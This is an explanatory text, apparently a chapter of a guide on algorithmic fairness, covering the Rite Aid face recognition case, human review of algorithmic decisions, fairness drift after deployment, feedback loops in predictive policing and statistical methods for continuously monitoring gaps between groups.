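Face recognition in shops is a clear example of the effect of location. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Staff added photographs of suspects to a database, and many were blurry images from security cameras or phones. When the software matched a customer to a photograph,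 it sent an alert to employees' phones, often with an instruction to approach the person or ask them to leave.

The cameras were mostly in cities. According to the FTC, about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Together, these figures mean that a store in one of the latter areas was about six times as likely to have the system:

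(60% ÷ 20%) ÷ (40% ÷ 80%) = 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6

Customers there would have faced more false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. The FTC alleged that the software was not equally accurate, and that false alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly White ones. The two effects multiply, so if a customer is six times as likely to be scanned and twice as likely to trigger a false alert when scanned, the overall risk of a false alert is 12 times as high. Testing the software alone would reveal only the doubled rate of false alerts per scan.

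The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not enforced its standards for image quality, and had barely trained its staff. The company also had no procedure for recording how often alerts were false or what employees did about them. The investigators therefore looked for alerts that could not all be right. Over five days, a single photograph in the database produced over 900 alerts at more than 130 stores across the country. This method proves that many alerts were false but can't give an overall error rate, because an isolated false alert can't be told apart from a true one.

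Employees followed customers around stores, searched them, accused them in front of family and friends, and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black customer when the photograph behind the alert showed a White woman with blonde hair. The employees had the photograph and could have caught the mistake without any expertise.

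Rite Aid settled without a trial, so no court tested the allegations. It disputed them and said the system was a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier. The order banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid used a similar system in the future, it had to test for accuracy, including differences by race and sex, tell customers when it acted on an alert, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so there is no record of how well these conditions would have worked.

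### Two ways that reviewers can go wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting an output that the reviewer should have rejected given the available evidence, as the Rite Aid employees did. *Selective overriding* means rejecting outputs more readily for one group than for another in similar cases. Over-reliance passes on whatever bias the system has, while selective overriding can add to that bias or, as in the earlier welfare example, cancel it out.

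A deployer can distinguish over-reliance from selective overriding by giving staff cases whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose the welfare agency mixes 100 old flags that later proved wrong into its caseworkers' queue, 50 from each group, with no consequences for the claimants. If the caseworkers dismiss only 10 in each group, they are relying too much on the tool. If they dismiss 40 in group A and 20 in group B, they are overriding selectively. The agency should also include correct flags, because otherwise caseworkers who dismiss everything would appear to do well.

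The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Encouraging staff to question the tool may reduce over-reliance, but it also gives them more opportunities to override it selectively.

### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, as shown by their names and memberships, and the researchers controlled the quality of their résumés. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed biased recommendations even though they rated the AI's advice as poor or unimportant.

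The participants were recruited online and had no job at stake, so professionals might behave differently. To test this, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. With the fair AI, their decisions were less biased by gender, but their own preferences still had some effect. This is stronger evidence that experience alone doesn't enable people to notice bias, although the decisions were still hypothetical.

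One practical reason reviewers miss bias is that it is a pattern across many decisions, while a recruiter sees one shortlist at a time. If a tool ranks a man above a slightly more qualified woman, the ranking may look reasonable. A recruiter would have to compare hundreds of rankings to see that the errors always favor men.

A more accurate tool can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendation more automatically and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. If an employer buys a more accurate tool, its reviewers may therefore provide less protection than before.

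### Judges and risk scores

Studies of courts show more overriding of algorithms, perhaps because judges have more authority and are used to deciding alone. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) analysed more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

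*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined who benefited from the same law. Judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Location also mattered, because judges in counties with more White defendants followed the default more often. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends, which fits only partly with Albright's findings. The two studies measured different outcomes, since a defendant who must pay bail may still be able to afford it and so avoid detention.

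A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found less change. The court gave the judge a risk assessment in some of nearly 1,900 cases and withheld it in the rest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found little overall effect on decisions, though the assessment appeared to prevent some needlessly harsh decisions for women and encourage harsher ones for men rated as risky. Randomisation gives this trial the strongest design of the court studies, but results from one county can't show how judges behave elsewhere.

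Overriding an algorithm's recommendation helps only if the judge knows something that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this for bail decisions. Courts can observe whether defendants break the conditions of release only when judges release them, so the study compared judges who received similar cases more or less at random. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. This difference is lost in the average, and a court that banned all overrides would also lose those that improve on the algorithm.

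Differences in overrides are not always mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that Virginia judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high scores suggested. They were following a long-standing view that young people are less to blame. The score measured only the risk of reoffending, so overriding it was consistent with the purpose of sentencing. An analyst who counted overrides by age would find a large gap, and would need the judges' reasons to interpret it.

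### Is a human reviewer enough?

The Home Office relies on human review to protect people from the bias in the police database. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. This last requirement is valuable, but the published test excluded the operators' review, so it doesn't show whether operators correct the software's errors or do so equally well for each group.

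Checking the list for the suspect is hard because the software searches millions of faces for the most similar ones, so the wrong people on the list tend to look very much like the suspect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists produced by a system for checking passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did 20 percentage points better.

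Police inspectors have since found weaknesses in the safeguard. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises their November 2026 findings. UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases, officers relied on a match without making enough other checks. They also failed to record some searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The phrase "some cases" doesn't show how often these problems occurred, and missing records make a rate hard to calculate.

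Human review can obscure responsibility for an AI system's errors. Thames Valley Police wrongfully arrested a man named Choudhury after face recognition flagged him as a possible suspect. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force accepted that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest, but concluded that this was not racial profiling. Its answer to the complaint relied on the officers' own assessment of the images, which had not prevented the arrest.

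*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found the same problem more widely. Green argues that people usually can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems appear acceptable. Green proposes instead that an agency be required to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm.

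The best evidence that human review can help comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. The gap between the rates at which Black and White children were referred for investigation was 20% for the algorithm and 9% for the staff. This shows that review can reduce a disparity, though it doesn't prove that the staff's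 decisions were better.

Human review can therefore help under certain conditions, but it is not a sufficient safeguard in general. The Allegheny staff had information that the score did not include, such as what the caller had just told them, and the facial examiners had a skill that ordinary users lacked. A reviewer who sees only the score, or who must clear hundreds of cases a day, has neither advantage.

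The order of work matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by having them make their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that introduces such designs should expect complaints and check whether staff find ways around them.

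### What the deployer should record

A deployer can see most of these effects by keeping a fuller version of the log suggested earlier for the welfare agency.

| Record | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, software version and site, with the date of each change | Whether harm rose after a particular decision, and who was exposed | A provider may update the software without telling the deployer |
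| Output shown and decision made, by group | Over-reliance and selective overriding | Groups may differ in how often the output is wrong |
| Reason for accepting or overriding | Whether reviewers used information that the system lacked | Staff may pick the first option on a menu |
| Time spent on each case | Reviews too short to involve reading the file | A short review may mean an easy case, and an open file isn't always being read |
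| Appeals and complaints, with their results | Errors that reviewers missed | People can't appeal against a system they don't know about |
| Final outcome | Whether the output and the override were right | Nobody learns the outcome of a case that was never pursued |

Reviewers should record reasons for accepting an output as well as for overriding it. If only overrides require an explanation, agreeing with the system becomes the quickest way to finish a case. The reason should name the evidence, such as "employer confirmed the claimant's hours", because "reviewed and agreed" doesn't show that the reviewer checked anything.

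Appeals are a particularly weak measure on their own. Choudhury did not learn how the police had identified him until he complained. NPCC documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but a force can report such an arrest only if someone traces it back to the search. If group B appeals less often than group A, the agency should find out whether its members know they can appeal.

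Equal override rates can also hide errors that affect one group more than another. Suppose reviewers dismiss 30% of flags in both groups, but 30% of the flags are wrong in group A and 50% in group B. Even if every dismissed flag was wrong, another 20% of group B's flags would be wrong and still lead to an investigation. The blind re-examination of flags described earlier would reveal these errors.

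## Why a system that passed its tests can become unfair

A test before release measures how a system treats one set of people at one time. *Fairness drift* is a change in the differences between groups after release, and it can happen even if nobody changes the system. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term more narrowly, for predictive performance that changes differently across groups. The broader meaning is useful in hiring because the gap between groups' selection rates can grow while the model's predictive performance stays the same.

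The causes fall into five kinds:

| What changes | Example in hiring | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The people | One group starts applying through a different source | The model, and how it scores any given applicant |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | Living near the office no longer predicts who stays in the job | The applicants, their scores and the selection rates |
| The model or its prompt | The vendor releases a new version | The applicants and the staff |
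| How staff use the output | Recruiters stop reading files outside the top ten | The output |
| The data, because of the system's own decisions | The employer retrains the tool on people the tool selected | Everything outside the organisation |

Several causes can act at once. A pandemic, for example, changes who comes to hospital, what their symptoms mean and how staff work. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one model for detecting sepsis produced 43% more alerts, and its users temporarily switched it off.

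### The same model with different applicants

Take a hiring tool that selects 60% of applicants who come through staff referrals and 30% of those who come through a job website, whatever their group. While both groups split evenly between the two sources, each has the same selection rate:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

Then the referral scheme stops reaching most of group B, so that 10% of its applicants come through referrals and 90% through the website. Group B's rate becomes

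0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%

Group A's rate is still 45%, so the impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold. The tool has not changed, and it still treats applicants from the same source alike.

Whether the tool is flawed depends on why it gives referred applicants an advantage. They may do better in the job. Or the tool may have learned that past managers hired people their colleagues knew. In that case it was flawed from the start, but the release test could not reveal this because both groups were then equally likely to be referred. Either way, the employer should find out why the referral scheme no longer reaches group B.

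### The same applicants with different outcomes

A tool can also become less fair while its selection rates stay the same. Suppose a tool rejects everyone who lives more than an hour from the office, which excludes 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B. It selects everyone else, so the selection rates are 90% and 75%, a ratio of 0.83. At first, only 10% of the rejected applicants in each group would have stayed in the job for a year, so the tool wrongly rejects 10 people in group A and 25 in group B. Then the firm allows remote work, and 60% would stay. The tool now wrongly rejects 60 people in group A and 150 in group B, but its selection rates haven't changed.

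*Progress in sepsis prediction models* lists new clinical practices, new testing equipment and changing patterns of disease among the reasons models become less accurate over time.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured fairness drift using records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They used the 2013 records to build models that predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. Race was not an input. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

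They also ran a second version of each model that software updated whenever its predictions became less reliable for patients as a whole. These updates were recalibrations, which adjust the predicted probabilities without rebuilding the model. The software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The results varied widely:

| Model and groups | Measure | Gap without updates | Effect of recalibration |
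|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, Black and White | Accuracy | Stable | None |
| Pneumonia, Black and White | Accuracy | Grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, women and men | Accuracy | Grew | Gap returned almost to its original size |
| Mortality, women and men | Accuracy | Grew | Gap grew less |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Accuracy | Grew | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Calibration | Shrank | Gap stayed stable, and was larger in later years than without updates |

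The calibration gap between men and women shrank because the predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Recalibration then helped men more, probably because men had about ten times as many operations and so made up most of the data used for the updates.

Accuracy, the share of patients the model correctly classed as high or low risk, can mislead too. In 2013 it was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. But among patients who later developed pneumonia, the pneumonia model caught a smaller share of women than of men, by about 18 points. That estimate is uncertain because few women had surgery. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have worried about men and overlooked the missed pneumonia cases among women.

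Davis and colleagues tested whether each gap followed a steady trend, which doesn't establish whether it became large enough to matter to patients. With about 40,000 operations per quarter, even a small trend can be statistically significant. The researchers also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. The study is good evidence that gaps can move in either direction and that updates have mixed effects, but weaker evidence of how much harm the drift would cause.

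### Did the update reduce the gap?

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, found that running the old and new versions of a model on the same recent cases can give the wrong answer about whether an update narrowed the gap between groups. This can happen even though the method is sensible and separates the effect of the update from changes in the population.

One reason is that chance makes small gaps look larger. Even if two groups have identical true positive rates, a sample will almost always show some difference between them, and if an analyst records only the size of that difference, positive and negative differences can't cancel out. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the old model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, while the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the update has widened the gap by 5 points. With 500 qualified people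 in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model's measured gap averages about 2 points instead of zero, so the update seems to have widened the gap by only about 3. Averaging ten such comparisons makes the estimate steadier but doesn't correct the underestimate.

The method used to calculate the margin of error also affects what an audit concludes. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 cases per period, and applied two standard methods to the same data. The first method produced 78 correct conclusions about the change and 3 wrong ones. The second produced 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that falsely reported a smaller gap. The second method reached a conclusion more often, but about 10% of its conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% for the first. Most audits were inconclusive under either method, which a team should expect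 when an update has changed the gap by only a few points.

Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's results separately, because an update can close a gap by levelling down.

### When the vendor changes the model

A deployer that uses a vendor's model may not know when it has been updated. Narla points out that the vendor can retrain the model on its own schedule or replace the algorithm while overall accuracy, the figure most dashboards show, holds steady. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical models, gives a similar warning. Narla tested a monitoring method on simulated drift, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

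Language models make the problem more common because vendors update them often. Suppose an employer uses one to score résumés out of ten and invites everyone who scores at least 7. The tool selects 45% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.89. A new version then gives every applicant one point less. If 15% of group A and 20% of group B scored exactly 7 under the old version, the selection rates fall to 30% and 20%, and the ratio to 0.67. The new version ranks the applicants in the same order, but the otherwise harmless change of scale causes adverse impact because the employer kept the cut-off at 7.

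The deployer can also cause drift by editing its own prompt, as the résumé experiments by Karvonen and Marks suggest.

In principle, an auditor could work out in advance which updates would barely change a model's measured fairness. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this for statistical parity, the difference between two groups' selection rates. The owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor then uses a sample of cases scored by the current model to look for candidates the owner could switch to while keeping nearly the same parity gap. Ajarra and Basu call these the "prospect class".

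They prove that the number of cases needed to find at least one such candidate grows roughly in proportion to

SP dimension ÷ (tolerated error)²

The SP dimension measures how many different patterns of selection across the two groups the candidate models can produce. More flexible models need more data, and halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many cases. If the candidates are infinitely flexible, no sample is large enough. That case is mainly theoretical because real models have a limited number of parameters, but a large language model could still need an impractically large sample.

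The guarantee has two limits that matter for a deployer. It applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so it would not have prevented the drop to 0.73 in the referral example, where the model never changed. It also covers only selection rates, so a new model could select the same share of group B as before but choose the wrong people.

### When staff change how they use the output

Staff can cause drift without any change to the software. The welfare agency's caseworkers might at first dismiss flags equally often in both groups. If the office that serves most of group B then loses staff and stops checking every flag, more people in group B will face an investigation. New habits can also fade, as they did among Kentucky's judges.

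### Feedback loops in predictive policing

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs shape the data that people later use to train or judge it. The best-known example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Two neighbourhoods might have equal amounts of crime, but because of past patrols, police records might contain 55 crimes in the north and 45 in the south.

1. The software predicts more crime in the north, because it has more records from there.
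2. Police send the week's patrol to the north.
3. The patrol finds 10 crimes. It would have found 10 in the south too, but nobody looked.
4. The police add the 10 crimes to the records, and the software makes its next prediction.

After ten weeks the records contain 155 crimes in the north and 45 in the south. The north's share has risen from 55% to 78%, although both areas still have the same amount of crime. Someone who checked the software against these records would conclude that its predictions were excellent.

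Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea by comparing drug crime records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software, for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts where policing will happen rather than where crime will happen.

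This disparity came from bias in the original records, not feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places where it had already sent police. The simulation shows how a feedback loop would work, but it relied on the assumed 20% increase and did not use predictions from any police force.

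Critics of Lum and Isaac's study objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records included reports that led to no arrest. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison. These are reasonable answers about the mechanism, but they don't establish how strong the effect was for the crimes PredPol did predict.

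In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. They also found that reports from residents weaken a loop but can't remove it. In the example above, suppose residents of each neighbourhood also report five crimes a week. After ten weeks the records contain 205 crimes in the north and 95 in the south, so the north's share is 68% instead of 78%. That share keeps rising towards 75%, because 15 of the 20 crimes recorded each week are in the north.

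Ensign and colleagues showed that changing the software's inputs can prevent the runaway effect. The general idea is to give less weight to crimes that police discover in places they visit often. The police also need to patrol every area at least occasionally, because no weighting can correct for places they never visit.

Evidence from actual use is less alarming. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. But both methods could have been equally biased if the analysts relied on the same skewed records. The founders also had an interest in the result.

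### Outcomes that nobody observes

Because employers see only how their own hires perform, even one that checks its results carefully can miss a large error:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 300 | 300 |
| Hired and did well | 240 | 240 |
| Rejected, but would have done well | 70 | 280 |
| Share of suitable applicants hired | 77% | 46% |

The selection rates are equal, and 80% of the people hired from each group do well. But the tool misses more than half of the suitable applicants in group B, and ordinary records don't show this. If the employer retrains the tool on its 600 hires, the new version will learn only from the kind of applicants the old version selected. Randomly sampling rejected applicants, as recommended earlier, is one of the few ways to find the error.

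Medical predictions can change the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a British heart attack model, warns that using a model in practice can make it less accurate. If doctors act quickly on high scores and the treatment works, later records will link the warning signs with good outcomes. A model retrained on those records may then underestimate the danger. If one group gets prompt treatment more often than another, the size of this error will differ between them.

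### How a fairness constraint can do harm later

A remedy for bias can also have delayed effects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

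75*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

The average change is zero when *p* is two-thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. To make money, it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its borrowers' credit scores rise on average. If it must approve Black and White applicants at the same rate, it has to lend to more Black applicants with low scores. When Liu and colleagues simulated this rule with 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, the Black group's average score fell, even though the rule was meant to help that group.

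The result depends on the bank's costs and on which fairness constraint it must meet. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, the bank lent so cautiously that requiring equal approval rates did not lower the group's average score. Requiring equal true positive rates, which means approving the same share of people who would repay, did not lower the average score in either case. Liu and colleagues also found that a constraint is less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating a group's ability to repay.

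The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't affect anyone's score. But someone refused a loan might lose a chance to build a credit history, which would strengthen the case for the constraint. The study gives lenders a reason to track what happens to their borrowers as well as how many they approve, but because of these limits it isn't a general argument against equal approval rates.

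### Disparities that stay the same or shrink

Drift is not inevitable, and it doesn't always increase unfairness. Race-based gaps in the readmission model stayed stable for ten years, and in Barcelona the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap between racial groups' rates of positive predictions stayed between about 1 and 3 percentage points across the test years, even with a simulated recession. Recalibrating the model by group reduced the disparities without reducing its overall accuracy.

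A model can get worse at its task even as the performance gap between groups shrinks. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026) took models trained on earlier data and tested them on national surveys from 2018 and 2022. The difference in performance between girls and boys was smaller in the later surveys. The models also worked better for rural children than for urban ones, which was not the case in the original test. But the main model correctly identified only 56.2% of stunted children in 2018 and 53.1% in 2022.

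## Setting up continuous monitoring and acting on an alarm

Gaps between groups can grow, shrink or reverse after release, so someone has to keep measuring them and know what to do when they change. There is little agreed guidance on how to do this. In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, which drew staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants complained of a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools, and said it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. There is still no general answer to who should monitor a system or how often, but an organisation can decide both for a particular system before it goes into use.

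### The monitoring plan

A hypothetical employer uses a hiring tool to screen 300 applicants from each of two groups every month. The tool selects about 40% of them, and at release the selection rate for group A was 1 percentage point higher than for group B. The employer's plan might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log | For every application: date, job, site, software and prompt version, score, cut-off, recruiter's decision and reason, final result. A separate file holds each applicant's group |
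| Measures | Each group's selection rate, and the gap between them, after the software's screening, after the recruiter's review and at the job offer |
| Window | One month |
| Minimum group size | 100 people per group in each window. Smaller groups get a longer window, and someone reads their rejected applications |
| Limits | A cumulative sum with an allowance of 3 points and a limit of 8, explained below |
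| Extra check | Rerun 500 saved test applications whenever the software or the prompt changes |
| Owner | A named analyst and a named deputy, neither of whom has hiring targets to meet |
| Authority | The owner can suspend the tool at any site for 30 days without anyone's approval |
| Fallback | Two recruiters read each application independently while the tool is off |

A plan's entry on authority is the easiest to leave vague. UK police chiefs dropped their stricter match threshold soon after forces complained, so the plan should specify who can stop a system and what evidence they need before restarting it.

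The window and the minimum group size depend on how much results vary by chance. With 300 people per group and selection rates near 40%, chance typically moves the monthly gap by about 4 percentage points in either direction. The typical shift is about 7 points with 100 people per group and about 13 with 30.

Comparing error rates takes even more people, because a true positive rate is calculated only from those who have the predicted property. Using simulated patient records, *KAISEN* calculated the smallest gap in error rates that its tests could reliably detect. When the smaller group contained about 149 patients with the disease, that gap was 15 percentage points. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group contained about three such patients, and the smallest detectable gap was more than 100 points, so the test could not have reliably detected any gap. The paper recommends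 printing this figure beside each result, so that readers can tell whether there is no gap or too few people to detect one.

Some software steadies the results for small groups by mixing in an assumed rate. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a free monitoring tool with this option. The user writes a rule such as "warn if the difference between two groups' rates exceeds 5 points", and the tool checks it as decisions arrive. If an AI system selects none of ten applicants from a small group, adding 20 imaginary applicants with a 40% selection rate would raise the group's rate from 0% to 27%. This prevents many false warnings but can also hide a real problem, so the monitoring plan should record the assumed rate and show the raw counts.

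A long window can hide patterns too. Baumeister and colleagues used their tool on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions for December 2025. Software handled over 90% of decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden. The researchers suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators, though the records don't show whether the automated decisions were worse.

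### Early signals and late outcomes

An employer knows its selection rates the day the tool runs, but it may take a year to learn whether the people it hired do well. The monitoring plan should separate evidence about selection rates from evidence about job performance at each stage.

| Stage | Available within days | Available after months |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Forms started and finished, by group and source | Comparison of applicants with a labour force survey |
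| Screening | Selection rates, scores, missing data | True positive rates, from a reviewed sample that includes rejected applicants |
| Recruiter's review | Overrides, reasons, time spent on each case | Blind re-examination of accepted and overridden recommendations |
| After the decision | Offers, complaints | Job performance, length of stay, results of appeals |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies how to monitor risk systems through substitute signals before the true outcomes are known. These signals can fail. In the earlier remote-work example, selection rates stayed the same while wrongful rejections rose. An early signal is therefore a reason to investigate, but a month without one is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

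Comparing groups before all outcomes are known can mislead an analyst. Suppose the welfare agency opens 100 investigations in each group, and 40 in each turn out to be unjustified. After two months, it has closed 30 of the unjustified cases in group A but only 15 in group B, whose members more often need an interpreter. It has also closed 30 justified cases in each group. The unjustified share of closed cases is then 50% in group A and 33% in group B, although the true share is 40% in both. The agency can avoid this by following everyone flagged in a given month for the same length of time and reporting how many cases in each group are still open.

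### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

Suppose the tool treats both groups equally and the analyst runs the z-test described earlier once a month, using only that month's applicants. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

When there is nothing to detect, weekly independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this, because it divides the significance level by the total number of tests, and monitoring with no fixed end has no such total.

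Adding each month's data to the earlier data doesn't solve the problem. An ordinary test is valid if the analyst chooses the sample size in advance and looks once. If the analyst keeps looking and stops as soon as the result is significant ("peeking"), the test will eventually produce a false alarm.

Using credit, census and insurance data, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, ran an ordinary test on one batch of decisions after another until it found unfairness. In some settings, this procedure flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. Halving the significance level with each new batch mostly controlled the false alarms, but the test then took longer to detect unfair models.

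### Tests that stay valid at every look

Chugg and colleagues propose a test based on an imaginary gambler who suspects the tool of bias. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(*a* − *b*)]

Here *a* is 1 if the tool selects the person from group A and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is defined the same way for group B. The stake, λ, can be positive or negative, but the gambler must choose it before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.5, wealth rises by half when the tool selects only the person from group A, and falls by half when it selects only the person from group B. If the tool selects both or neither, wealth stays the same.

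If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, those wins and losses are equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm when wealth reaches that level, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system is still at most 5%.

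If the tool is biased, the gambler's wealth tends to grow. With selection rates of 50% and 30% and the best possible stake, wealth reaches 20 after about 75 pairs on average. With rates of 45% and 40%, it takes about 1,200 pairs, because detecting a gap one quarter as large takes roughly 16 times as much data. The real method takes longer because it has to estimate a good stake from earlier results.

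An employer may not want an alarm for a gap of half a point, so Chugg and colleagues include a version with a tolerance. The gambler divides the money between two games, one for each direction of bias, and can expect a profit only when the gap exceeds the tolerance. Detection slows sharply when the true gap is only just above the tolerance.

The test also works if the model or the applicants change, but it is slower to detect bias that appears after a long fair period. If the gambler has lost 90% of the money by then, the remaining 10% has to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm. Restarting the game at intervals helps, and *What Changed?* (2026) refers to a restarted version that keeps a guarantee against false alarms. In the paper's simulations, a betting monitor without restarts raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes. There were only ten runs for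 each type of data, so the true false alarm rate may be above zero.

The same idea can produce confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval for the gap has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one time chosen in advance. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) also constructs intervals with a 95% chance that all of them, past and future, contain the true value. These intervals are wider, but an analyst can act on them at any moment. The paper's monitors take less than a millisecond to update after each decision.

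The method assumes the underlying process doesn't change. When the monitor lacks data on something that affects a decision, such as an applicant's credit score, the method also assumes the process has settled into a steady state. These assumptions are doubtful just after a change, so the intervals suit a stable system better than a drifting one.

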